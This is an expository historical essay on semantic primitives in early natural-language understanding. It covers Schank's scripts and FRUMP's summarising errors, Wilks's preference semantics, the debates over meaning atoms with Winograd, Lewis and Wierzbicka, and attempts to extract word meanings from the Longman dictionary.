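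Two earlier stories show such errors. In March 1979 UPI reported that a bomb had exploded in Jerusalem around the time the leaders of Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in Washington. FRUMP had a script for agreements but none for bombings, so its summary said only that Egypt and Israel had agreed to a treaty. Another article reported that Arab states had pledged money to help Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, fight an invasion from Tanzania. The word "pledged" wasn't in FRUMP's vocabulary, so it used the script for fighting and reported that Amin had sent troops into Tanzania.

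DeJong added the missing words and a new script for the bombing, and FRUMP then chose the right script for both stories. But in its new summary of the second, FRUMP reported that the Arab nations had given Amin the money, when according to the article they had only pledged it. FRUMP made a similar mistake in a case that DeJong presents as a success. The United States had announced that it was ready to resume diplomatic relations with Iraq. FRUMP recognised the situation from the meaning of the whole phrase, without a keyword, which was what DeJong wanted to demonstrate, but it reported that the two countries had established diplomatic ties. A script's list of expected events helps a program find them in a text, but also makes it easy for the program to miss that an event hasn't happened yet.

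Lebowitz saw a different weakness in FRUMP, which missed interesting parts of a story if the script it had chosen at the start did not explain them. His own program, IPP, read news about terrorism and could change its predictions when a story contained something unexpected that was important to that subject.

DeJong believed that FRUMP could grow, because its dictionary entries were simple and a larger vocabulary would not slow it down. He estimated that FRUMP would have understood twice as many stories that day if it had known all the words, and concluded that the largest obstacle was the work of adding four or five thousand more. This claim is uncomfortably close to the one he had criticised in other people's programs, but he had better grounds for it because FRUMP already worked on some real news.

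### Doctors, dentists and shared scenes

Scripts were also a theory of human memory. Schank and Abelson supposed that people who read a dull restaurant story store little more than the particulars, such as John, lobster and the name of the restaurant, and a pointer to the script, and that they rebuild the rest from the script when they recall the story. This theory predicts that they will "remember" events that the story never mentioned.

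To test the prediction, Bower and colleagues had each of 18 students read 18 short stories. Some were variants of one another, such as visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor, and each variant left out different steps. For example, John checked in with the doctor's receptionist, but the dentist story did not mention Bill checking in. When the students wrote down what they remembered, they included steps that had not been in the story. These steps made up 19 per cent of what they recalled if they had read only one variant, 31 per cent if they had read two and 28 per cent if they had read three.

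A second experiment with 45 students measured recognition. The students rated each sentence from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). Sentences they had read averaged about 5.5, and false ones about 1.8. Steps that belonged to the script but not to the story averaged 3.91 when students had read one variant, 4.62 after two and 4.81 after three.

The first result, that people fill in missing steps, supported scripts. The second was a problem for them, because reading about the doctor made people surer that they had read things about the dentist that they had not. If people store a doctor script and a dentist script separately, a story that uses one should not affect their memory of a story that uses the other. The effect appeared even where the wording had little in common, as when a nurse takes John's blood pressure and a hygienist X-rays Bill's teeth. But Bower and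 colleagues noticed this comparison only after they had collected the data, and they warned that the materials weren't balanced for it.

They explained the confusion with a more general script for visiting a health professional. Schank rejected this solution. He had always thought of scripts as rooted in particular experiences, and a general script raised the question of where to stop generalizing. People might also confuse a dentist's waiting room with an accountant's, which would require a script for office visits in general. He began to wonder whether people have a dentist script at all. He also admitted that his group had not run into the problem before because its programs stored hardly any memories that could be confused.

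Another objection, a practical one, was that scripts duplicated knowledge. A restaurant script and a department-store script both contain a scene in which somebody orders something, but the two scenes are stored as unrelated data. If a program learned from restaurants that polite customers get better service, it couldn't use this in the department store. Eugene Charniak had already raised a similar objection in a study of knowledge about painting. He stored the fact that paint sticks to things in one place, so that a program could use it for other activities too.

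Schank replaced scripts with memory organisation packets, or MOPs. A packet contains only what is particular to its own level and takes the rest from more general packets. In Lytinen's illustration, the steps of a visit to the doctor come from three of them:

- The packet for getting any service supplies going there and paying.
- The packet for visiting a professional's office supplies making an appointment and sitting in a waiting room.
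- The doctor packet supplies the medical problem and the treatment.

A lawyer packet shares the first two, and a car-wash packet shares only the first. People would then naturally confuse a doctor with a dentist, because both waiting-room scenes rest on the same general one. The experiments fit this account, but they also fit Bower and colleagues' single general script. They show that people use some of the same knowledge in similar situations, but not how many levels that knowledge has.

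### A vocabulary without a limit

Packets remove duplicate knowledge, but they also add names. Lytinen's example starts with three scripts, for the doctor, the lawyer and the car wash, and ends with five packets. The extra packets become worthwhile as the system covers more kinds of office visit, since each needs only a small packet of its own. Somebody still has to write that packet and decide which general packets it belongs under.

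The vocabulary grew at every stage. Scripts cut down the unguided inference that had swamped MEMORY, but each situation needed its own script. Goals and plans handled stories that had no script, but added categories, named plans and rules for conflicts. DeJong added "issue skeletons" above his scripts to connect one news story with the next. In his skeleton for a labour dispute, failed negotiations can lead to a strike, the strike to more negotiations, and successful negotiations to a vote. Schank and Jaime Carbonell introduced a further set of basic acts for actions with social consequences.

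Schank then added structures for similarities between situations that have no events in common. In one of his examples, a person heard that marijuana had been scarce and had then become plentiful at a higher price, and was reminded of the oil shortage. The structure for this case combines a recurring need, a scarce product, unscrupulous sellers and the advice to wait and pay more. Colleen Seifert and her colleagues tested whether readers make such connections, using pairs of stories with the same moral. In one pair, a professor offers a student new equipment only after the student has decided to leave, and a man proposes only after the woman has found someone else. Reading a sentence from one story made people significantly faster at responding to a sentence from the other only when the experimenters told them to think about the theme. People can evidently use such structures, but it is doubtful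 that they do so automatically whenever they read, as the programs were meant to do.

By 1980 Schank held that there were "a great many possible levels of description", each with its own primitives. At one level, having a magazine makes it possible to read it. At another, the reader has to hold it, open it and turn the pages. He thought neither level was more correct and that the right amount of detail depended on the reader's purpose. This is sensible, but it gives up much of what a canonical form was supposed to provide. If two programs describe the same event at different levels, they need further rules to identify their descriptions as equivalent.

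In 1992, Lytinen wrote that nobody seemed to take seriously any longer the idea that such a small set of elements could cover the concepts behind all natural languages. The theories that followed had a "virtually unlimited" vocabulary, and the primitive seemed to have disappeared. He did not regard the work as a failure, and thought one principle had survived from the acts to the packets, which was to group knowledge by the inferences it supports. PTRANS had done this for verbs of movement. The restaurant script groups sitting down, ordering and paying because each lets a reader infer the others. He argued that a program with rich, well-organised knowledge searches much less, and pointed out that many other representations of meaning still ignored the principle.

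This defence is fair to the design. FRUMP's successes came from this kind of grouping, and the packets were a real improvement on separate scripts. But the list of situations, plans and themes was open-ended, so a researcher could no longer hope to write all the rules, as had seemed possible with only a dozen acts. The 92 stories that FRUMP had no script for give an idea of how many structures were missing even for a single day's news.

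### Readers without a partner

Schank's group had started with conversation. Around 1971 he was working on exchanges such as one in which one person offers a piece of chocolate and the other replies, "I just had an ice cream cone". To understand this as a refusal, a program has to infer that people accept chocolate to eat it, that eating it satisfies them, and that the ice cream has already satisfied the speaker. The group then turned to connected text, because people do not normally understand sentences in isolation.

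SAM, PAM and FRUMP read stories without the writers there to correct their misunderstandings. In conversation, if a friend mentions the explosion in Jerusalem and the listener replies, "So they've signed the treaty?", the friend can say, "No, a bomb went off." FRUMP could not check its summary with anyone, so DeJong had to find the mistake himself and write the missing script. The restaurant script covers what people generally expect of restaurants, but it has no slot for whether a particular listener has accepted that John ate the lasagna.

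## The dispute over whether meaning atoms exist

Schank's vocabulary outgrew its dozen acts, but that may only mean he chose the wrong atoms, or too few. Yorick Wilks, who worked on machine translation at Stanford in the early 1970s, used about 70 atoms for a different purpose, to choose between the senses of a word. He tested his program on translation because people can judge whether its French is right without knowing anything about its internal notation. Wilks (1975) remarked in *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English* that dialogue systems are notoriously difficult to assess.

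### Decoding "drink"

Wilks wrote one formula for each sense of a word. His elements include entities such as MAN and STUFF, actions such as CAUSE and FLOW, and cases such as SUBJ (who acts) and OBJE (what the action affects). An asterisk marks a class of elements, so that `*ANI` covers people, groups of people and animals. This is the formula for "drink" as an action:

    ((*ANI SUBJ) (((FLOW STUFF) OBJE) ((SELF IN) (((*ANI (THRU PART)) TO) (BE CAUSE)))))

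| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(*ANI SUBJ)` | Preferably, a living being does the drinking |
| `((FLOW STUFF) OBJE)` | Preferably, what it drinks is a liquid |
| `(SELF IN)` | The liquid ends up inside the drinker |
| `((*ANI (THRU PART)) TO)` | It goes in by an opening in the drinker's body |
| `(BE CAUSE)` | The action causes something to be somewhere |

The last element, CAUSE, is the head of the formula and gives the sense's most general category. From "John drank the water", the program can infer that the water is now in John and that it went in through an opening.

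The opening is meant to be the mouth, but the formula fits the nose equally well. Wilks admitted that such general elements can hardly express anything as specific as "mouth". He still thought it "simply irresponsible" to add MOUTH to the list, since adding an element for every awkward word would produce about as many elements as words.

### Preferences instead of prohibitions

"Crook" has two formulas, one for a man who does bad things and one for a shepherd's staff. When the program reads "The big policeman interrogated the crook", it looks first at the heads of the formulas and compares them with a stored list of patterns. With the criminal, the heads are MAN FORCE MAN. With the staff, they are MAN FORCE THING. Both patterns are on the list, so the program counts the preferences that each reading satisfies:

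| Preference | Criminal | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| "Big" describes a physical object (the policeman) | Yes | Yes |
| A human does the interrogating | Yes | Yes |
| A human undergoes the interrogating | Yes | No |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

The program keeps the reading with the higher total, which Wilks called the denser one. Katz and Fodor's rules instead choose between senses by throwing out any that break a restriction. Wilks objected that people have no trouble understanding a sentence about a car drinking gasoline. In his system, preferences only rank the available readings, so if there is only one, the program accepts it, however odd.

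Two sentences about an earthquake show the difference. In "I heard an earthquake singing in the shower", either the speaker or the earthquake could be singing. The program prefers a living being as the singer, so it picks the speaker. In "I heard an earthquake sing in the shower", the grammar allows only the earthquake to be the singer, and the program accepts that reading.

The same counting settles some pronouns. In "I bought the wine, sat on a rock and drank it", "it" is the wine, because only the wine is a liquid. Counting fails for "The soldiers fired at the women and we saw several of them fall", since soldiers and women are equally able to fall. The program still has to choose, because French has different pronouns for the two. Wilks added the common-sense rule that a living thing struck by something tends to fall. The program used such rules only when counting had failed, whereas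 Rieger's MEMORY drew every inference it could from every statement.

Preferences give the program no way of telling when an unusual reading is the intended one. If a story were about a shepherd who has gone mad and interrogates his crook, the program would presumably still choose the criminal. It is also hard to say how often the method worked. Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist who reviewed Wilks's work decades later in *Semantic primitives* (2007), credits him with a working program that had a dictionary of 600 words, far from negligible for its time, and translated a range of English paragraphs into French. She also notes that his papers reuse a fairly small number of examples, and that by his own account the testing was modest.

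### Six claims about primitives

In 1978 Terry Winograd, also at Stanford, wrote in *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies* that the argument over primitives had become "both pugnacious and confused". He thought that people were comparing primitives with two different things. Chemists discover their elements, so no two chemists would propose different sets, whereas mathematicians choose the basic notions of a field and could choose others that work as well. Schank was talking like a mathematician when he said he had happened on a set of acts that was adequate so far, but like a chemist, making a claim about a fact of nature, when he argued that listeners convert what they hear into one standard form.

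Winograd listed six features that people associate with primitives. A researcher can claim some of them without the others:

| Feature | What it requires | A difficulty or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finitude | The list is small and stays fixed as the system covers more | Wilks's list grew from 54 elements in 1967 to 80 in 1975 |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything of interest can be built from the list | A list of bodily acts has trouble with "delay" |
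| Completeness | The analysis contains all the information about the thing | Wilks said no structure of primitives would separate "hammer", "mallet" and "axe" |
| Independence | No primitive can be defined by means of the others | KILL has to go if it means "cause to die" |
| Canonicality | Each thing has exactly one analysis | Schank stopped his chains of instruments wherever it suited him |
| Irreducibility | Nobody can break a primitive down further within the same theory | Chemical elements do break down, but in physics |

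Winograd knew of no system that was pure in this sense. He found Wilks's system one of the hardest to understand, because Wilks insisted that it used primitives although it had few of these features.

Winograd thought most of the arguments for primitives in artificial intelligence supported something weaker, which he called a distinguished subsystem, a small group of terms that a system uses repeatedly to describe other terms. These terms may themselves be definable, and they need not capture the whole meaning of anything. A program can still use them to share rules between verbs, even if the descriptions leave a lot out. Winograd counted Schank's later lists of goals, plans and themes as distinguished subsystems.

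He also saw a drawback in reducing every sentence to a canonical form. To flee is to go somewhere, but fleeing supports inferences that other kinds of going do not. Once a program has broken "flee" into its elements, it has to recognise that combination again before it can draw those inferences. It can avoid this by storing "flee" itself and expanding it only when a task requires it, such as comparing a new sentence with an old one. Storing the word also lets the program leave a vague remark vague until a detail matters, as people do, instead of having to settle the meaning as soon as the sentence arrives.

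### Translation into "Markerese"

The philosopher David Lewis, who had proposed the finite account of common ground in 1969, attacked semantic markers a year later, calling their language "Markerese" (Lewis 1970). He wrote that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." He objected that somebody can translate an English sentence into Markerese without knowing what would make the sentence true, which he regarded as the first thing to know about a meaning.

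In the entry for "bachelor", for example, the markers (Human) and (Male) seem to explain the word only because readers already know what "human" and "male" mean. Replacing them with the numbers 17 and 42 throughout the system would not change how the program runs.

Wilks did not try to supply truth conditions. According to Spärck Jones, he answered that processing language is a different job from building logical models of truth, and that trying to guarantee that "seek" always means "try to find" is hopeless. He also accepted the most damaging-sounding part of the charge, that primitives never lead outside language. He endorsed another author's comparison of primitives to English pound notes, which carry a promise to pay and can be exchanged for other things, but never for gold.

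Winograd agreed with Wilks that Lewis's objection has no bearing on the technical dispute about primitives. But he thought Wilks was wrong to treat it as a bad argument in that dispute, because it concerns a separate question, how symbols relate to the world. Building a program that can hold a dialogue does not answer that question, because the program also uses symbols and needs the same explanation.

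Lewis's point is sound, but it applies to any symbolic representation. The entry has(speaker, folder-1) is no more connected to a real folder than an entry written in primitives. In conversation, a user who knows where the folder is can partly make up for this by telling the program that its record is wrong.

### No correct vocabulary

Wilks was more troubled by which primitives to choose. In *Primitives and Words*, he wrote that he knew of only two effective systems in artificial intelligence that used them, Schank's and his own, so an argument about details would be "something of a private fight". He gave two tests for a list. No two primitives should cover nearly the same range of meaning, and a list for general use should not lean towards one subject. If most of the actions on a list were bodily ones such as moving, expelling and ingesting, he would wonder how it could express "divide",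 "specify" or "undertake". He named nobody's list as an example, but Schank's includes MOVE, EXPEL and INGEST.

These tests can expose a bad list, but many different lists could pass them. Wilks didn't mind, because by 1975 he regarded a set of primitives as a small natural language, for which it makes no sense to ask for the correct vocabulary. He wrote that the only final test of a set was whether computations that used it succeeded. Wilks (1968) had taken a similar view of word senses, pointing out that one dictionary may separate a stake in a business from a stake in a race while another lumps them together, so a program can only choose the right sense relative to a dictionary.

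He did have one piece of indirect support. A project at the System Development Corporation had put *Webster's Third* on tape and counted how often each word appeared in its definitions. Apart from words like "a" and "the", the 80 most frequent were "pretty close" to his own list.

A program's success is a weak test when nobody can tell which part of the program produced it. Winograd complained that researchers reported that a whole system worked but did little to evaluate precisely which parts of the notation had been critical or how an alternative would have performed. If Wilks's program translated a paragraph correctly, the success might have come from the 70 elements, the list of patterns or the method of counting.

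Wilks also changed his mind about keeping words out of formulas. He had criticised Schank for leaving the English word "gun" in a diagram of "John shot Mary". Wilks now proposed to put "gun" and "bullet" into his own formula for "fire at", provided each had its own formula elsewhere. Without those formulas, a program that expects a gun won't recognise a bow and arrow as the same sort of thing, and it can't tell whether "colt" means a weapon or a young horse.

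But if words are allowed in formulas, every word could be treated as a primitive. Wilks compared this to a map drawn at a scale of a mile to the mile. Nothing in theory rules it out, so his case for a small set of primitives had become a practical one. Without a small set, each new word needs a new primitive, and no rule covers more than one word.

### Experiments on definitions

If meaning atoms exist, it should be possible to define other words with them. Jerry Fodor, who had devised the theory of markers with Katz, later doubted this. In *Against Definitions* (1980), he and three colleagues tested the common view that "break" means "cause to break". On that view, the meaning of "John broke the cup" has two clauses, one in which John causes something and one in which the cup breaks. The meaning of "John bit the apple" has only one, and the apple is the direct target of what John does. People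 should then sense a closer tie between John and the apple than between John and the cup.

The linguist Cliff Goddard describes the experiment in a footnote to *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives* (1998). By his account, people compared how closely subject and object were related in sentences of both kinds. Their judgements did not differ significantly between the two, and Fodor and his colleagues concluded that such structures in the meaning of words have no psychological reality. Goddard rejects that conclusion.

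Goddard replies that they tested a bad definition. His own definition of "X broke Y" begins "X did something to thing Y". This makes the cup a direct target, just as the apple is, so there is no reason to expect a difference. This is a good answer to the experiment, which counts only against "cause to break" and other definitions of that form. But definitions are hard to refute if a defender can rewrite one after each failure. Goddard says he has independent evidence for his version, and the strength of his reply depends on that evidence.

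Goddard cites other experiments, which supposedly show that people take no longer to process "bachelor" or "break" than to process their definitions. Critics argued that a listener who had to take each word's meaning apart would need extra time. The psychologist Susan Carey reported this result as a problem for the traditional view, but suggested two explanations that would resolve it. The researchers may have picked the wrong definitions, or people may build up a concept from simpler ones when they learn it and then use it whole. Goddard accepts the second explanation and quotes Leibniz, who compared most reasoning to playing the piano partly from habit.

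These results are the biggest problem for Schank, because he claimed that listeners convert what they hear into primitive acts. Wilks made no such claim and doubted that a psychological justification for primitives meant anything. He noted that the evidence that people forget exact wording would fit just as well if they stored binary numbers.

Many words also have no sharp boundary. Winograd mentions experiments in which people were clear about the typical cup but unsure where cups end and bowls begin. A definition that works like a checklist can't reproduce this. People also stretch words. If "spend" means paying money for something, the definition has to be loosened to cover "I spent a week in Boston".

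### Sixty words for everything

Goddard was defending the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a theory the linguist Anna Wierzbicka had been developing since 1972. Its primitives, called primes, are meanings of ordinary words, such as I, YOU, SOMEONE, WANT, KNOW, SAY, DO, GOOD, BAD, BECAUSE and NOT. Wierzbicka and Goddard argue that linguists have to analyse meaning in ordinary language because readers can't understand technical symbols until somebody explains them in ordinary words. They hold that the full meaning of any complex word can be restated in simpler words, and that all languages share the simplest meanings.

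They call such a restatement an explication. Wierzbicka's explication of "X lied to Y" has four lines:

| Line | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| X said something to person Y | Lying is a kind of speaking, and it has an addressee |
| X knew it was not true | An honest mistake is not a lie |
| X said it because X wanted Y to think it was true | A joke or a novel is not a lie |
| people think it is bad if someone does this | The word carries a social judgement |

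The last line is about what people think of lying in general, so it can still hold when somebody lies to spare a friend's feelings. The explication also contains the word "true", although in 1998 TRUE was only a candidate prime.

Explications can allow for typical cases too. Goddard's example for "happy" describes a person who thinks that some very good things have happened, that they wanted such things and that they don't want anything else now. To be happy is to feel something *like* what that person feels. Wierzbicka can distinguish "happy" from "joyful", "pleased" or "content" by changing the person's thoughts. This partly answers the objection about typical cases, at least for words of this kind.

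The number of primes has grown as well, from 13 in Wierzbicka's 1972 proposal to about 30 in 1992 and nearly 60 by 1998. The theory has clearer criteria for removing a prime than Schank's and Wilks's lists had. A candidate fails if somebody defines it without circularity or if some language has no way to express it. ON fails both tests. Goddard defines it by saying that one thing touches another and can therefore stay in the same place for some time, and Cantonese apparently has no term that unambiguously means "on". Earlier candidates such as "imagine" and "world" were dropped because some languages lack an equivalent, and even "sun", "hand" and "break" aren't universal.

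The harder cases are languages that seem to use one word for two primes. German speakers say "wenn" both for "if Clare comes home" and for "when Clare comes home". Goddard replies that German has separate words for WHEN in other contexts. In Pitjantjatjara, an Australian language, the verb "kulini" can mean think, listen or heed, and an anthropologist had claimed that speakers can't tell these concepts apart. Goddard answers that each sense occurs in its own type of sentence, so the verb has three meanings, as English "see" can mean perceive or understand. He reasonably relies on evidence from grammar, but a theory that can count one word as several can accommodate many apparent counterexamples. Other linguists have argued that Biblical Hebrew has no word for BAD and that Yucatec Maya has none for BEFORE and AFTER. Goddard wrote that he had convincing answers but did not give them in that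 paper.

Goddard agrees with several criticisms of other people's primitives. Carey had argued that children can't build their first concepts from theoretical features like "tertiary", which one linguist used to analyse words such as "thick" and "thin". Melissa Bowerman, who studied how children learn language, had objected to "support" as a primitive because the English word covers support from any direction, while the nearest German verb covers only support from below. Goddard says that neither criticism affects BIG, SMALL or WANT, which children use early and often.

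Wierzbicka and Goddard disagree with Wilks about whether there is one correct list of semantic primitives. Wilks was content for there to be any number of equally good lists. Goddard writes that his theory would be in trouble if several sets worked equally well and nobody had grounds for choosing between them.

Even a correct list of primes would help someone building a conversation program less than it might seem. Goddard explicitly says he is not claiming that people normally compose their thoughts in primes or break sentences down into them as they listen. His theory therefore does not support having a program translate each sentence into atoms. A program would also need inference rules for the explications. A person who reads that X wanted Y to think something sees at once that Y may now believe it, but a program can infer this only if somebody has written a rule about wanting and thinking.

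### Dozens or thousands

Mark Lauer, who built programs to interpret noun compounds such as "dinner plates", accepted that meanings could be built from a finite set of elements but thought Schank and Wilks had far too few. If so few were enough, Lauer (1995) argued in *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, languages would presumably have words for them, children would learn those words early, and lexicographers could define all other words with them. But MBUILD, Schank's act of forming a new thought from old ones, does not match a word that children learn early. The makers of the Longman learners' dictionary tried to use as few defining words as possible and still needed more than 2,000, many with several senses. Lauer concluded that a workable set would have thousands of elements, and his own programs used over a thousand for nouns alone.

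The argument about children does not apply to Wierzbicka's primes, because children learn those words early. The dictionary shows how many words lexicographers find convenient, which may be more than the smallest possible number. But a shorter list makes definitions longer. The explication of "happy" takes eight lines, and a program would have to store all of them and match them against what a user says. Lauer's evidence is therefore stronger against using a very small set as a working vocabulary than against the possibility that such a set exists.

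Lauer kept another of Wilks's ideas, that expectations about meaning should guide the choice between readings, but he expressed those expectations as probabilities. His approach is to choose the most probable meaning that the grammar and dictionary allow. In "Moles feed on insects", moles could be animals or a chemist's units of quantity, but animals are more likely to eat. Wilks, however, had insisted that preferring what is normal is quite different from expecting it with some probability. Lauer thought the early systems had failed partly because their builders tried to do without a separate grammar. Branimir Boguraev, who made what Spärck Jones considers the most substantial attempt outside Wilks's group to apply Wilks's ideas, returned to conventional grammatical parsing.

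Wilks moved a long way towards larger vocabularies. Spärck Jones traces Wilks's primitives to a research group in Cambridge that worked on translation in the 1950s and used the classes of a thesaurus as units of meaning. His formulas were much richer than thesaurus classes but still coarse, so many words for types of weapon would have shared one formula. In 1978 he therefore proposed a new kind of entry for detailed facts about the world. For "My car drinks gasoline", a program would look up its facts about cars, find that they use fuel, and interpret "drink" as "use". Wilks never implemented this, and Spärck Jones calls the apparatus "increasingly baroque".

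By 1987 Wilks and his colleagues were working with about 1,000 primitives selected from the defining words of the Longman dictionary, and they hoped to reduce the number further. The elaborate bracketed formulas had apparently gone, and the primitives served more as simple category labels. Wilks still held that every language program needs primitives somewhere and that the right ones depend on the task. Spärck Jones, who was sympathetic, observed in 2007 that no good set had emerged.

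### Which objections count against every set

Lewis's objection applies no matter how many primitives there are or what form they take. A translation into sixty English words explains no more about truth than a translation into Schank's acts. The experiments on speed, though limited, count against any theory that people break words into primitives as they listen, and a longer or better list of primitives would not change that. Despite both objections, a program can still use primitives to store information and draw inferences.

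The other difficulties depend on what a researcher claims for a particular set of primitives. Carey's and Bowerman's criticisms apply to abstract or technical primitives, and Wierzbicka avoided them by choosing ordinary words. The case of "hammer", "mallet" and "axe" shows that a set like Wilks's cannot be complete. The linguist Ray Jackendoff kept primitives but gave up completeness, accepting that some meaning is left over after the analysis. In a review of Jackendoff's 1990 book, Wilks quotes a coding of "drink" that is built around CAUSE, as Wilks's own is, and points to rules that work as preferences. Wierzbicka does not accept that any meaning is left over, so she has to show, word by word, that an explication can capture the whole meaning.

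A conversation program can manage with Winograd's weaker version, in which a modest set of general terms supports shared rules and the program also keeps the user's own words. If a user asks for a hammer, the program can use the general terms to infer that a hammer is a physical object someone can hand over, and the word itself to avoid offering an axe. The program then needs an entry for "hammer" and for every other word users might bring up. Wilks's translator had 600 entries, all written by hand. Spärck Jones thought Wilks was right to turn to dictionaries in the 1980s, because nobody can properly test an approach based on word entries without many of them.

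## Extracting meaning from dictionaries

By the 1980s, publishers had tens of thousands of word entries on the computer tapes they used for typesetting. A researcher with such a tape had a machine-readable dictionary, which is an ordinary dictionary in electronic form. The researcher could hope that a program would extract from it the knowledge that Wilks and Schank had written by hand. Many researchers chose the Longman Dictionary of Contemporary English, published in 1978 for people learning English as a second language.

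### Two thousand words to define the rest

Longman's editors wrote nearly all their definitions from a list of about 2,000 common words, called the defining vocabulary. If those words were enough to explain all the others, perhaps lexicographers had already found a set of semantic primitives by trial and error. A program with good representations of the 2,000 words could then build representations of the rest from their definitions.

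The tape also carried several sets of codes. Detailed grammar codes show, for example, whether a noun can be counted. They were one reason Boguraev and Briscoe, in *Large Lexicons for Natural Language Processing* (1987), called the dictionary "uniquely appropriate" as the core of a language system. Semantic codes sort words into types such as movable solid, plant or abstract, and subject codes assign them to fields such as music or electrical engineering. The semantic codes are themselves a small set of primitives, which Longman's lexicographers had arranged in a hierarchy.

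However, the 2,000 defining words have far more than 2,000 meanings. Guo's *Converting Language Computation into Mathematical Operations* reports that, on the tape, the 2,166 defining words have 24,115 sense definitions, or about eleven each, while the other 25,592 words have about two each. Common words have many senses, so a definition that is easy for a learner to read leaves a program with many senses to choose between. When the editors used a word from outside the list, they printed it in small capitals and could add a number to show which entry they meant. They gave no such help with the defining words, although a program needed it most there.

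### From "flute" to "thing"

Programs that extracted knowledge from definitions mostly went through the same steps:

1. Parse the definition.
2. Find its head noun, which usually names the kind of thing the word stands for.
3. Record a "kind of" link from the word to the head noun.
4. Choose the sense in which the definition uses the head noun.
5. Look up that sense and start again.

In 1990, Guthrie, Slator and colleagues, in *Is there content in empty heads?*, described a program at New Mexico State University that did all this for Longman's nouns. Its parser had just over 100 grammar rules and handled only the language of definitions, but it could parse 95 per cent of definitions completely.

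Longman defines a flute as a "musical instrument with finger holes", shaped like a pipe and made of wood or metal, which the player blows across. The parser finds the head noun, "instrument", which has three senses:

| Sense | Meaning | Semantic code | Subject code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object that helps people in their work | Movable solid | Tools |
| 2 | An object that people play to make musical sounds | Movable solid | Music |
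| 3 | Someone or something that an outside force seems to use | None | None |

The program looks for a sense with the same semantic code as the word being defined or, failing that, the nearest more general code. If senses tie, it compares their subject codes. If they are still tied, it takes the sense listed first, because Longman tends to put common senses first. "Flute" has the semantic code for movable solid, which leaves senses 1 and 2 tied, so the program uses the subject code for music to choose sense 2.

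The head noun of sense 2 is "object", which has five senses. None has the code for movable solid, but the first has the more general code for solid, so the same rules select it. Its whole definition is "a thing". The chain runs from flute to musical instrument to object to thing. A program that follows it can infer that a flute is something people play, but can infer almost nothing more from the definitions near the top.

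The rest of a definition also contains information. Wilks, Fass and colleagues, in *Machine Tractable Dictionaries as Tools and Resources for Natural Language Processing*, give the example of an ammeter, defined as "an instrument for measuring" electric current. Their program recognised the words "for measuring" and used them to fill a slot for the ammeter's purpose.

Some head nouns are misleading. A canteen, in one British sense, is a set of knives, forks and spoons. An earlier program skipped "set" as an empty word, which would make a canteen a kind of knife. Guthrie and colleagues kept "set" as the head and added a separate link for the members. The codes could also cause problems. Longman coded "banana" as a plant but the relevant senses of "fruit" as solids, so the program found no match and fell back on the first sense, which happened to be correct.

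In *Genus Disambiguation*, Bruce and Guthrie tested the program on a random sample of 520 definitions, and it chose the right sense about 80 per cent of the time. Always taking the first listed sense, without using any codes, was right 76 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 90 per cent after Bruce and Guthrie chose the senses of fewer than ten troublesome words by hand, most of them abstract ones such as "part" and "quality". The codes therefore added about four points over taking the first sense, and the choices made by hand added another ten. Even at 90 per cent, errors build up along a chain. If they are independent, three links in a row will all be right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

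### Guo's seed vocabulary

Longman defines a trip as a journey and a journey as a trip. A person who knows one of the words can learn the other from its definition, but a program that has no meaning stored for either can extract only that the two are related.

Cheng-ming Guo, who worked with Wilks at New Mexico State, dealt with such circles by coding a seed vocabulary by hand and having a program build the rest of the dictionary from it. In 1988, Wilks and colleagues put the seed at 1,200 words with an average of three basic senses each, which meant coding about 3,600 senses by hand. They expected the program to build more than 95 per cent of the finished dictionary.

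Guo tested whether the seed was sufficient by running what he called defining cycles. A new word passed if the definitions of its first three senses used only words from the seed, and he added it to the seed at the end of the cycle. He tried the remaining words again in later cycles, when the seed was larger. After three cycles, every word in Longman's defining vocabulary had passed, and Guo expected a fourth to add the rest of the dictionary. To break the circle of "trip" and "journey", he would put one of them in the seed and let the program define the other.

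These cycles tested words, so a definition passed if it contained a seed word, even in a sense nobody had coded. Because a program has to work with senses, Guo also needed a schedule that ordered them so that the program would have representations of the senses in a definition before trying to analyse it.

Of the later estimates of the seed, one was lower and one higher. *Providing machine tractable dictionary tools* (Wilks, Fass, Guo and colleagues, 1990) reduced it to 1,000 words and 2,000 senses. Guo later reported that Longman used about 4,000 senses to define its own defining vocabulary. Guo also compiled a small dictionary of these senses, with a sense number on every word of every definition. The number of atoms depends a good deal on whether one counts words or senses, but either count is far larger than Schank's dozen acts or Wilks's 70 or so elements.

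Tony Plate, another member of the group, tried to avoid coding any meanings. He counted how often each pair of defining words occurred together in the dictionary, which gave nearly two and a half million numbers. The group hoped to use them to choose between senses, since a sense of one word is more likely to be right if its related words overlap with those of neighbouring words. The numbers measure how strongly two words are related but not in what way. For instance, they could link "flute" and "blow", but not indicate that a flute is something a person blows.

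### How small a seed can be

Suppose someone draws an arrow from each word in a dictionary to every word it helps define. A seed of already known words is enough to learn the rest if removing it breaks every circle of arrows. A learner can then take the remaining words in an order where each definition uses only known words.

Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) analysed several dictionaries in this way in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*. They first removed every word that didn't help to define another, and repeated this until no such words were left. About 10 per cent of the dictionary remained. The smallest sufficient seeds were about 1 per cent of the dictionary. Guo's 1,200 words were about 4 per cent of the words in Longman, but he was looking for a practical seed and had no guarantee that it was the smallest. Finding the smallest seed is an NP-complete problem, which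 means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every dictionary.

Every dictionary they studied also had a huge number of smallest seeds. "Trip" and "journey" are defined in terms of each other, so a seed needs only one of them, and either will do. A dictionary whose only circles were ten separate pairs like this one would have 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, smallest seeds. A word in one seed can therefore be defined using the words in another. The words in a seed are a convenient place to start, but nothing about the dictionary marks them as the atoms from which all other meanings are built.

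This fits Wilks's view that there is no single correct list, but it doesn't refute Wierzbicka, because she does not accept a dictionary's definitions as they stand and tests her primes by whether every language can express them. Bullock (2011), in *NSM + LDOCE*, used her primes to rewrite the definition of each word in Longman's defining vocabulary. This gave him a non-circular dictionary of 2,000 words and, indirectly, non-circular definitions for everything else in Longman. He tested his definitions by asking students to identify the words from them. His dictionary shows that a person can remove the circularity by writing better definitions, which is a different task from extracting knowledge from the existing ones.

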